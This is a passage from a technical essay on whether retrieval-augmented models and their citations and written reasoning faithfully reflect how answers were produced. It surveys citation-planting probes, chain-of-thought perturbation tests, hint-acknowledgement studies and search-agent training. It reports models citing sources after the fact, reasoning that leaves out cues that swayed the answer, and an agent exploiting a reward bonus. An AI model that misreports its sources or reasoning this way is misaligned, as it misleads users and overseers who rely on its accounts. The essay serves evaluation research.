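Contrastive decoding helped, but beam search, which keeps several candidate answers during generation, helped more. GenDiE did best, though its most accurate version still failed to give the passage's answer about 15 per cent of the time.

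Steering the internal activations had a smaller effect. Lou and colleagues tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one dataset, it raised the share of questions on which the models followed substituted answers from between 36.7 and 52.6 per cent to between 55.5 and 65.4 per cent. When there was no conflicting passage, the steered models got wrong between 8 and 15 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. That loss matters less in a pipeline whose answering step is supposed to use only the evidence. Augenstein's group compared a wide range of techniques, from prompts to internal interventions, and found that none clearly outperformed the others.

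Both contrastive decoding and steering need access to the model's probabilities or activations, which many commercial services do not provide. More importantly, all these remedies only raise the share of answers that follow the evidence, while a reader usually wants to know whether a particular answer does. To check this, a developer can run the substitution test on that answer and flag it if the reply does not change. The test takes one extra call and works with any model, but code or a person must identify which name to replace. It also checks only that name, so the model could still have supplied another step of the reasoning from memory.

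## Citations attached after the answer

The substitution test shows whether an answer follows the evidence that a pipeline passed to its answering step. Many systems have no separate answering step. In a single call, the model receives the question and several retrieved passages, then writes an answer that cites a passage by number for each statement. All the passages stay in the prompt while the model writes, so nothing forces it to use the passage it cites, or any passage.

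### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties that earlier evaluations often confused. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
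3. The document had a causal influence on the statement.

If a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees, its citation may be correct, but it fails the third condition. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They illustrate the possible combinations with a question about the capital of Germany, and the table shows the same combinations for the Curie question.

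| | The cited sentence influenced the answer | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | The model reads "Warsaw lies on the Vistula", uses it and cites it. | The model recalls the Vistula and cites the same sentence. |
| It does not support the answer | The model learns from sentence 1 that Curie was born in Warsaw, recalls the river and cites sentence 1. | Given the Danube version, the model recalls the Vistula and cites "Warsaw lies on the Danube". |

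Only the top left case is faithful, because the definition requires support as well as influence. A reader can catch both cases in the bottom row by checking the cited sentence, but the two cases in the top row produce the same output. A system that looks up its sources only after writing the answer is always in the right-hand column.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same. Their experiment uses the second test.

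### The planting probe

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, illustrate the experiment by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*.

1. **Answer.** The model receives five passages, answers "Heath Ledger" and cites passage 1, from an article about Ledger. Passage 4 summarises the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
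2. **Plant.** The experimenter copies four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and runs the model again.
3. **Check.** The model gives the same answer but now cites passage 4, although passage 1 is still in the prompt and still supports the answer.

Wallat and colleagues published the first results from this probe in December 2024. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations, on questions from Natural Questions. They took the few words to which the model had attached a citation and planted them in one of three kinds of document.

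| Document that received the planted words | Plants | Model repeated the statement | Model cited the planted document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Document the model had cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the share of plants that were cited in the most favourable condition, not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The percentages exclude runs in which the model did not repeat its earlier statement. With those runs included, 39 per cent of the 702 plants in the middle row were cited for the original statement.

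Command R+ could also cite several documents for one statement, and on average it cited three. In one example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and kept its two original citations, but also cited a document about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address with "Carl Weathers" appended. The third citation is plainly bad, but the first two may have been faithful.

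A later version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), checks whether the planted documents could have supplied the answer. For each planted document that Command R+ had cited, the researchers ran the question again with that document alone. The model reproduced the statement in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 per cent for documents it had originally cited. Wallat and colleagues conclude that most planted documents did not contain the claim. The difference supports this, but the model also failed to reproduce the statement in most cases when given an originally cited document. The check did not include a run with no documents, which would have shown how many of these answers the model could produce from memory.

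### A control for the probe

A planted passage might attract citations for reasons other than the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control in which they left those words out and counted how often the model cited the passage anyway. The difference is the attributable rate:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

The main measure uses a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The control rate for this measure is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always chose the most probable next word, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

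In the control condition, which had no planted words, the experimenters swapped in a passage from a different question, and the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The control rate for these is 100 per cent, because the experimenters picked passages the model was already citing. After planting, the Qwen model cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Without the control, those figures would suggest widespread post-rationalization, but the attributable rate is negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim, the rate was between 11 and 20 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the planted statement, so the control does not by itself account for their 55 per cent.

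Khan and Bhuyan also stopped discarding answers that did not repeat the planted words. Instead, they found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original claim and checked which passage it cited. The model had written the planted words in the first place, so they appeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when they had not been planted.

### Results for a small model and three search agents

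The next table shows how often, in per cent, a citation moved to the retrieved passage with the planted words. Because the control rate is zero, these are also the attributable rates. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are research agents trained from the same Qwen model.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
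| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the original model's Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven. This fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is about one in eleven. All four of this model's rates are clearly above zero. Every model has a much lower rate on RAGTruth, which uses web text and has longer answers, but four datasets are too few to tell which of these differences matters. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor description of a model.

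The agents' developers used reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer; for R-Search, they also rewarded steps in its search. None of these rewards depends on whether a citation points to the passage the model used. Khan and Bhuyan checked whether citing improved as a side effect and found no sign that it had. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the original model on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate on all four, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 points).

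The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Seven points is a large change for rates this low. On Natural Questions, the results are compatible with Search-R1 having cut the rate by 6.9 points, or nearly half. On RAGTruth, a fall of 7 points was impossible because the original model's rate was only 2.9 per cent.

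The set-up may also have hidden an effect. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in search could not affect the comparison. But the agents had learned to search over several turns, and Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the original model. The questions it answered may have been easier to cite sources for. The study also did not include a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training. All four models are small by 2026 standards, and nobody has published results from this control for a current large model.

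Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the probe in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute because it needs no second model as a judge. However, they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn only to ignore stray fragments there.

### Why 14 per cent and 57 per cent are not comparable

The two studies differ in several ways besides the control, so comparing them does not show that the problem is four times smaller than first reported or that citation has improved since 2024. The control cannot account for the difference in their results, since it subtracts nothing from the main measure.

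- **The model.** Wallat and colleagues tested a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite. Khan and Bhuyan tested a general 7-billion-parameter one.
- **The number of citations allowed.** Command R+ could add the planted document to its existing citations. The Qwen prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the planted one.
- **The answers counted.** The 57 per cent covers only runs in which the statement reappeared. The 14 per cent has no such filter.
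- **The planted text.** Wallat and colleagues planted the exact words that Command R+ had marked with a citation. Qwen does not mark such words, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most letters.

The citation rule probably accounts for much of the gap, because adding a doubtful source is a smaller change than abandoning a good one. Running both models under both rules would show whether it does.

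### What a moved citation reveals

When four copied words shift the citation to the cartoon summary, the model is matching the wording of its answer to the wording of a passage, so the citation is a poor guide to where the answer came from. The shift does not show that the model answered from memory, however. It may have taken "Heath Ledger" from passage 1 and then attached the wrong passage number.

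Khan and Bhuyan point out that citing passage 4 could also count as following instructions, because the prompt told the model to use only the passages and the planted words are now in passage 4. The cartoon passage is about the Joker, and with "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end, it almost states the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

The planted words may also have landed in a passage that already partly supported the answer, since all five retrieved passages came from one document for 37 per cent of the Natural Questions items. When the passages came from a different question, which avoids this problem, the Qwen model's citations still followed the planted words in 2.1 to 10.8 per cent of cases, so some of the matching has nothing to do with relevance.

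The probe can also miss post-rationalization. A model that recalls an answer and then cites the passage that best supports it may keep that citation when four words appear elsewhere. The 14 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of citations that a model attaches to remembered answers.

Measuring that share requires Wallat and colleagues' first test, in which the experimenter changes the evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number or date throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated the original value in 8.2 per cent of the cases they could classify. The rate was 4.6 per cent when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by more than a century. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, the standard version of the test gave rates from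 1.2 to 15.7 per cent. Their first attempt had produced rates roughly twice as high for some models because they had overlooked the passage titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics".

The Qwen model attached a citation to all 35 answers it gave from memory and to 96 per cent of those it took from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not show which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard program that estimates whether a passage supports a statement, but it did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so checking for support does not distinguish these answers from the others.

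That explanation holds for ordinary passages but not for their experiment. They had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the 35 cited passages contained the value in the answer. The program could have caught all 35 with a simple text search for that value.

### How models decide what to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism that produces citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that answered it and once with an unrelated sentence, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. One example used a question about the capital of Uganda and the supporting sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The activations at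 the answer were not among the most influential.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that its decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer. This agrees with the surface matching in the planting probe. However, the sentence that named Uganda also answered the question, so matching names and recognising a useful source would have led to the same citations. Testing a sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital would distinguish the two explanations. Their experiment also tested whether the model cites a single document, while the planting probe tests which of five it cites.

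A user can also ask the model afterwards where its answer came from. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each word, which it can use when processing later words. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters reported their source using the results stored for the question and answer, rather than rereading the document and making up a plausible reply. After the model had answered, the researchers removed the stored results for the document or replaced them with those of another document, and the model's report never changed. They then copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run that had the same words but a different document. The report always switched to match that run.

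These reports therefore depend on something the model stored while answering, but they can still be inaccurate. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported the document as their source, though they would have answered "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues say that the stored information could reflect the presence of supporting evidence, its actual use, or both. The experiments also used simple facts and mostly one-sentence documents. A system that adds citations in a separate model call, using only the finished answer and some passages, would lose this stored information.

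### What a separate answering call would change

In a two-call pipeline, the code records which passages the answering call received, so no citation can credit a passage that call did not have. If the selector passes on a single passage, the code can attach the citation itself. The model then cannot take "Heath Ledger" from the article about him and cite the passage about the cartoon, because the answering call receives only one of them.

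The planted words could still mislead the selector into choosing the cartoon summary, but the error would often become visible because the answering call would lack the evidence it needed. In Wallat and colleagues' check, Command R+ reproduced its earlier statement in at most 21 per cent of cases when it had only the planted document. This suggests that most of the misplaced citations would have come with a different answer or none.

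If the selection contains several passages, the answering call can still attach the wrong number to a statement, just as a single call can. Parametric bypass, where the model answers from its training instead of the passages, also remains possible. A model trained on text about the film could still reply "Heath Ledger" when given only the cartoon summary, and the citation would correctly identify the only passage the call received.

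## Whether each step reasons the way its text suggests

An answering call that receives the right passages and cites them correctly may still produce its answer in a way readers would not expect. Suppose the selector passes on "Ilsa Torvane was born in Quendry" and "Quendry lies on the Tessarin", and the answering step replies "the Tessarin". A reader will assume that the model found her birthplace in the first sentence and its river in the second, but a model that outputs the last name in the selection would give the same reply. Because the names are invented, the model cannot have recalled the answer from memory, but it could have used this shortcut. The substitution test would not detect the shortcut either. Swapping the two sentences would expose it, because a model taking the shortcut would then answer "Quendry".

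This pipeline has information-flow faithfulness without reasoning faithfulness, but the reverse can also happen. A model might receive all five sentences in a single call, write "Torvane was born in Quendry, and Quendry lies on the Tessarin", and derive its answer from that text. It could have used the other three sentences, but in this case the text accurately describes how it reached the answer.

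A component may not do the job it is named after. Subramanian and colleagues showed this in 2020 for neural module networks, which answer a question by chaining small trained parts with names such as "find" and "count". The intermediate outputs these parts passed to each other differed from what their names implied. If training rewards only the final answer, a part called "find" can output almost anything that later parts can use. They made the parts behave more like their names by also training them on the intermediate outputs, with little loss of accuracy. Similarly, labeling a model call in a prompted pipeline the "inference step" does not ensure that it performs inference.

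### Disturbing the reasoning

The usual tests come from two 2023 papers. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning a model had written, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and Turpin and colleagues altered the prompt, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The table applies these tests to a single call in which the model receives all five Torvane sentences and reasons to the answer "the Tessarin".

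| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that suggests unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning off after its first few words and asks for the answer | The answer is still "the Tessarin". |
| Inserted mistake | Changes the birthplace in the reasoning to Brask and lets the model continue | The answer is still "the Tessarin". |
| Biasing hint | Adds "I think the answer is the Ommel" to the prompt | The answer becomes "the Ommel", and the reasoning does not mention the hint. |

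Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or put mistakes in it, and found that the answers often stayed the same. Turpin and colleagues found that features of the prompt, such as a suggested answer, changed models' answers, while the written reasoning justified the new answers on other grounds.

### Answering subquestions in separate calls

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used all three tests to find out whether splitting the reasoning between calls helps. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and their model had the same base model as Claude 1.3, an early version of the company's assistant. Their main method was factored decomposition.

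1. One call receives the question and the answer options, and writes a list of simpler subquestions. Some of these may refer to answers that are not yet available.
2. Each subquestion that is ready goes to a new call, which receives only that subquestion and some fixed instructions and examples.
3. The decomposing model receives the answers, fills them into the remaining subquestions, and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough information.
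4. A final call receives the original question, the options, and all the subquestions with their answers, and picks an option.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore did. One call answers when The Shins formed, and another answers when Paramore formed. Neither call receives the comparison or any hint the user may have attached to it.

The calls also receive no source text, so the model answers from its weights. The experiment therefore tests the effect of separate contexts, not of an evidence bottleneck. The final call is less isolated than the others because it receives the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it could still ignore answers that do not fit a bias.

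They compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with chain-of-thought decomposition, in which a single model call writes and answers the subquestions. The test used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets covering general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. The averages follow.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
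|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy under bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

For the truncation score, the researchers cut the reasoning off at every step and recorded how often the model already gave the answer it reached with the full reasoning. This rate averaged about 89 per cent across the cutting points with chain of thought and about 80 per cent with factored decomposition. The score is 100 per cent minus that average. For the test with added mistakes, the researchers used a separate model call to rewrite one randomly chosen step to include an error, and the model then regenerated everything after it.

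The bias figures are averages of two tests with quite different results. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one call and 9.2 with factored decomposition. When the correct option in every worked example was "A", chain of thought lost only 1.2 points and decomposition in one call only 2.8, while factored decomposition gained 2.1, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed to noise. The −3.6 in the table therefore understates how much a user's suggestion hurt factored decomposition, although the method still lost less than half as much accuracy as chain of thought in that test.

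Comparing the two forms of decomposition roughly shows how much the separate calls contributed. Mistakes changed the answer 24.0 percentage points more often under factored decomposition than under chain of thought, but using the subquestion format in a single call accounted for 19.1 of those points. For truncation and bias, the format alone helped little or made results worse, so the gains there seem to come from the separate calls.

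Separate calls can also reduce bias for the wrong reason. In one test, users described their own opinions before asking a question on the same topic, and an unbiased model would have disagreed with them half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7 per cent of its answers with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7 per cent with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as greater faithfulness, because the model's reasoning openly discussed the user's views. Factored decomposition probably led to more disagreement only because its badly phrased subquestions failed to elicit those views.

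### What a changed answer shows

If a model's answer changes after an experimenter inserts a mistake into its reasoning, the model must have used the altered text, but not necessarily in the way a reader would expect. A model that always outputs the last name in its reasoning would change its answer whenever a mistake changed that name, so it could score well on this test without doing any of the reasoning.

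The measure also counts every change of answer, even to an option the mistake does not imply. A model whose answers change easily would therefore look faithful. A stricter test would check whether the new answer follows from the mistake. It would also include a control in which the experimenter rewords a step without changing its meaning, which should not change the answer.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. The model continues writing after the mistake, so it can correct the error in a later step, and its final answer would then still follow from its text. Some inserted mistakes also don't affect the conclusion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If two-thirds is taken as the maximum share of answers expected to change, factored decomposition changed about half of the answers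 it should have, and chain of thought about one in seven.

Questions that are easy for the model also lower these scores. When it was shown worked examples but had to answer without reasoning, the model was right 79.7 per cent of the time, so it did not need the reasoning for most questions. The effects were smallest on the elementary science questions, which fits this explanation.

Hint tests measure only whether the reasoning leaves out one influence that the experimenter planted. A model could mention every planted hint and still misdescribe the rest of what it did. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to check any of these measures against. They tested only one model, which is very old by current standards.

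### A whole argument inside one call

Current models can do far more in one call than the 2022 selection-inference system, whose inferences were single sentences. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models as those that write out a thinking process before the final answer without being prompted to. Across the 12 such models in *Lie to Me*, the median length of this thinking ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens for a multiple-choice question. A pipeline's "inference step" can therefore contain a long argument with several changes of direction that the trace may record as one step. The bottleneck still controls what enters that step, but the model's own text is the only account of what happens inside it.

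Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested how well a model's written reasoning reflects the influence of a cue. They added cues to general-knowledge questions and looked only at cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Another model then judged whether the reasoning described the cue as affecting the answer. Merely repeating the cue did not count. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described its influence in 59 per cent of these cases, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model.

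How often models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on the cue. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a black square beside one of the options 25 per cent of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", models acknowledged the reply's influence only occasionally, if at all.

Chua and Evans suggest that training explains the difference between the two kinds of model. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct. They often train ordinary chat models on ratings of the entire response, and these ratings may favour a smooth justification over an admission that the model deferred to a professor. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of a rating model, it preferred responses that did not mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the rating models that developers used.

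*Lie to Me* repeated this kind of test in March 2026 with 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

These rates depend on the test and the judge as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in *Lie to Me*, but 39 per cent in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, who also reported 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* used more explicit hints and a looser standard of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, counted 69.7 per cent of the responses as acknowledging the hint, while a keyword search backed by three other models counted 82.6 per cent. When the hint was a professor's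 opinion, the two figures were 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. The keyword search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the professor, even if it dismissed the professor's view.

Models often fail to acknowledge the influence of an answer presented as their own, which matters for systems that pass the output of one call to another. *Lie to Me* found the lowest acknowledgement rate for any written hint, 35.5 per cent, when the hint claimed that the model had already given the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. When Chua and Evans inserted an answer as if the model had given it, the three reasoning models acknowledged its influence in at most 10 per cent of cases. A pipeline that supplies a draft or an earlier conclusion should therefore not rely on the next call to report how much that draft or conclusion influenced it. The pipeline's own records are more useful because they at least show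 that the earlier answer was in the prompt.

Developers also need to store the thinking text, because a pipeline that keeps only the final response loses most acknowledgements of a hint. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found these acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. *Lie to Me* interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised, but a reply to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention a hint.

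Influences that lead a model to the right answer may be the hardest to detect. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If this pattern extends to remembered facts, a model's reasoning would rarely mention memory in cases of silent bypass, where memory and evidence agree.

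Keeping a model's thinking does not show which part of its text the answer depends on. DeepSeek-R1 writes its thinking, then a shorter set of steps, then the answer, and Fu and colleagues applied their random-reasoning test to the thinking and the steps separately. On addition problems, replacing the thinking lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 99.4 per cent, while replacing the steps lowered it to 27.8 per cent. On ProofWriter, replacing the thinking lowered accuracy from 89.3 to 88.7 per cent, and replacing the steps lowered it to 79.3 per cent. The experiment shows only that the thinking had little further effect once the original steps were in place. The thinking may still have mattered a great deal, because the model wrote those steps afterwards and could have carried conclusions from the thinking into them.

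### Search agents whose thoughts and answers diverge

A search agent selects evidence and draws inferences in one continuous text, which alternates between thoughts, search queries and retrieved passages before ending in an answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked whether each query followed from the thought before it, whether each thought made proper use of the passages just retrieved, and whether the final answer appeared in the last thought.

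The agents usually searched for the information they described needing in their thoughts, but they used the results less well. On HotpotQA, a judge model found that Search-R1 properly used the retrieved passages in its thoughts only 56.4 per cent of the time.

The most striking result comes from a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correctly formatted output. The table gives averages over seven question sets, in per cent. The last column is for Zhou and colleagues' training method, VERITAS, in the version that adds a reward for using the passages.

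| Measure | Search-R1 | With format reward | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.1 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Thoughts that use the passages | 60.8 | 36.3 | 69.7 |
| Answers that appear in the last thought | 80.8 | 15.0 | 86.9 |

The format reward left accuracy almost unchanged, but the written thoughts no longer led to the answers. After retrieving a set of passages, the agent often issued another query without discussing what it had found. When it ran out of searches, it had to answer, and its last thought might be only that it still needed to find something out. On Natural Questions, 49.4 per cent of its answers were correct, but only 5.2 per cent of its answers appeared in the thought before them.

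The agent could do this because all the retrieved passages were still in its prompt. It may have taken the answers from those passages without writing anything down, or recalled them from memory. A separate call given only the question and that last thought would usually have had to answer from memory. This bottleneck between the thought and the answer would therefore have revealed a failure that did not show up in the accuracy figures.

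VERITAS rewards an agent mainly for correct answers, with a small bonus when its thoughts make use of the passages. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet decides the bonus. Its labels matched those of one of the researchers on 91 of 100 test examples. The same model produced the passage-use scores in the table, so part of the rise from 60.8 to 69.7 could come from the agent learning to write thoughts that this model scores highly. The increase in how often the answer appears in the last thought is better evidence, because a simple text search measures it and this version of the training did not reward it.

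When the bonus applied from the start of training, the passage-use score reached 76.6 per cent, but accuracy was 43.3 per cent instead of 44.7. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploiting the bonus at the expense of finding answers, so VERITAS introduces the bonus only after the first pass through the training data.

All three of their measures compare one piece of text with another, so an agent that post-rationalized its answers could still receive full marks.

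### Rewarding the steps that evidence supports

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) reward individual reasoning steps in *FaithRL*. Their model receives a question and a set of documents, reasons in a single call, and either answers or says that it does not know. The training data identify the evidence each question requires, and a verifier checks whether each step uses it. Training reinforces only the supported steps when a response scores above the average for its question, and penalises only the unsupported steps when it scores below. This avoids reinforcing bad steps that happen to lead to a correct answer or penalising sound steps that precede a wrong one.

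The score for the final answer depends on how the model performed before this training. With x₀ for its original share of correct responses and y₀ for its original share of wrong answers, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the model declines a question it could have answered} \\ -x_0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was originally correct on 59.2 per cent of the questions in MuSiQue-Full, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, and gave wrong answers to 16.3 per cent. With these rates, a correct answer earns 0.163 and a wrong one costs 0.592. If the documents do contain the answer, a model that is right with probability p gains by answering only when

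$$0.163\,p > 0.592\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.78$$

The share of this model's steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4 to 82.5 per cent during training. Two methods that rewarded only the outcome produced no meaningful improvement. The next table shows the model's results in per cent, averaged over three datasets. The remaining responses declined questions that the documents could answer.

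| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary reward for correct answers | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| New answer reward only | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| Step rule only | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| FaithRL (both) | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new answer reward, which penalizes guessing. Adding the step rule recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and reduced wrong answers a little further. Training requires questions with annotated evidence, which most collections of real documents lack, but the trained model can answer questions without annotations.

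A step in FaithRL counts as supported if it uses the required evidence, even if the model's answer was in effect fixed before that step was written. The rise to 82.5 per cent therefore helps readers who want to check the argument against the documents, but it does not show whether the argument produced the answer. An experimenter could test this by inserting mistakes into supported steps, before and after training, and comparing how often the answer changes to the one the mistake implies.

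## Tests that keep or remove the selected evidence

Inserting mistakes into a model's written reasoning tests whether its answer depends on that reasoning. To test whether the answer depends on the selected evidence, researchers remove either the selected sentences or everything else from the source text. If the answer depends on the selected sentences, the model should still give it when it receives only those sentences, and should become less confident when they are removed.

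### ERASER's two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores that researchers still use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its own answer after reading the full text x. Let m(r) be the probability of the same answer from the selection r alone, and m(x∖r) its probability from the text without the selection. Then

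$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

A good selection has a low sufficiency score, because the model loses little confidence when it reads only the selection, but a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses a lot of confidence when the selection is removed. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the selection. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which measures how removing attention layers affects explanations, treats this as a sign that the explanation may be unfaithful.

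Some methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a fixed set of words. For these, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and averaged the results. As a baseline, they also ranked words at random. On FEVER, where a model checks claims against Wikipedia text, words chosen by attention weights scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness and 0.122 for sufficiency, almost the same as random words, which scored 0.034 and 0.122. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by altering the input many times, did better on both, with scores of 0.212 and 0.014.

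### Sufficiency needs another reader

A two-call pipeline gets a perfect sufficiency score almost automatically. The answering step originally received only the question and the selection, so testing it on those inputs repeats the original call. The two probabilities are the same and the score is zero, whatever the selector chose. In the Curie example, sentences 2 and 3 with the reply "the Seine" would score as well as sentences 1 and 4 with "the Vistula". Running the selector again on its own selection would change little, since it would probably return the same sentences.

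DeYoung and colleagues gave select-then-predict systems no faithfulness scores. They considered these systems "inherently faithful" and reported only how well the selections matched human ones, with a footnote saying that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. The same exemption would apply to a pipeline with a dominant selector or one whose answering step replies from memory.

Comprehensiveness is not automatic, and it has two meanings in a pipeline. A developer can withhold the selection from the answering step, leaving it only the question. The developer can also delete the selected sentences from the source text and run both calls again, so that the selector picks the next best sentences. This second test shows whether the document has other evidence for the answer, but it shows little about how the answering step used the first selection.

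Sufficiency becomes informative when somebody or something other than the original answering step reads the selection.

| Reader | Problem it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads the full source text and then the selection alone | The selector left out text that would change the answer. | The model may know the answer without any text. |
| A model trained separately from the pipeline, reading the selection alone | The two steps shared a code, or a habit that other readers lack. | Both models may have learned the same facts. |
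| A person reading the selection alone | The sentences do not support the answer. | People also fill gaps from what they know. |

All of these readers test the selected text. Determining how the original answering step used that text requires the substitution test.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives the Curie question to a model that can read the full source text, and measures the probability it assigns to "the Vistula" under four conditions. The figures are invented.

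| Text supplied with the question | Probability of "the Vistula" |
|---|---|
| Full source text | 0.92 |
| Selection only | 0.90 |
| Source text without the selection | 0.85 |
| None | 0.83 |

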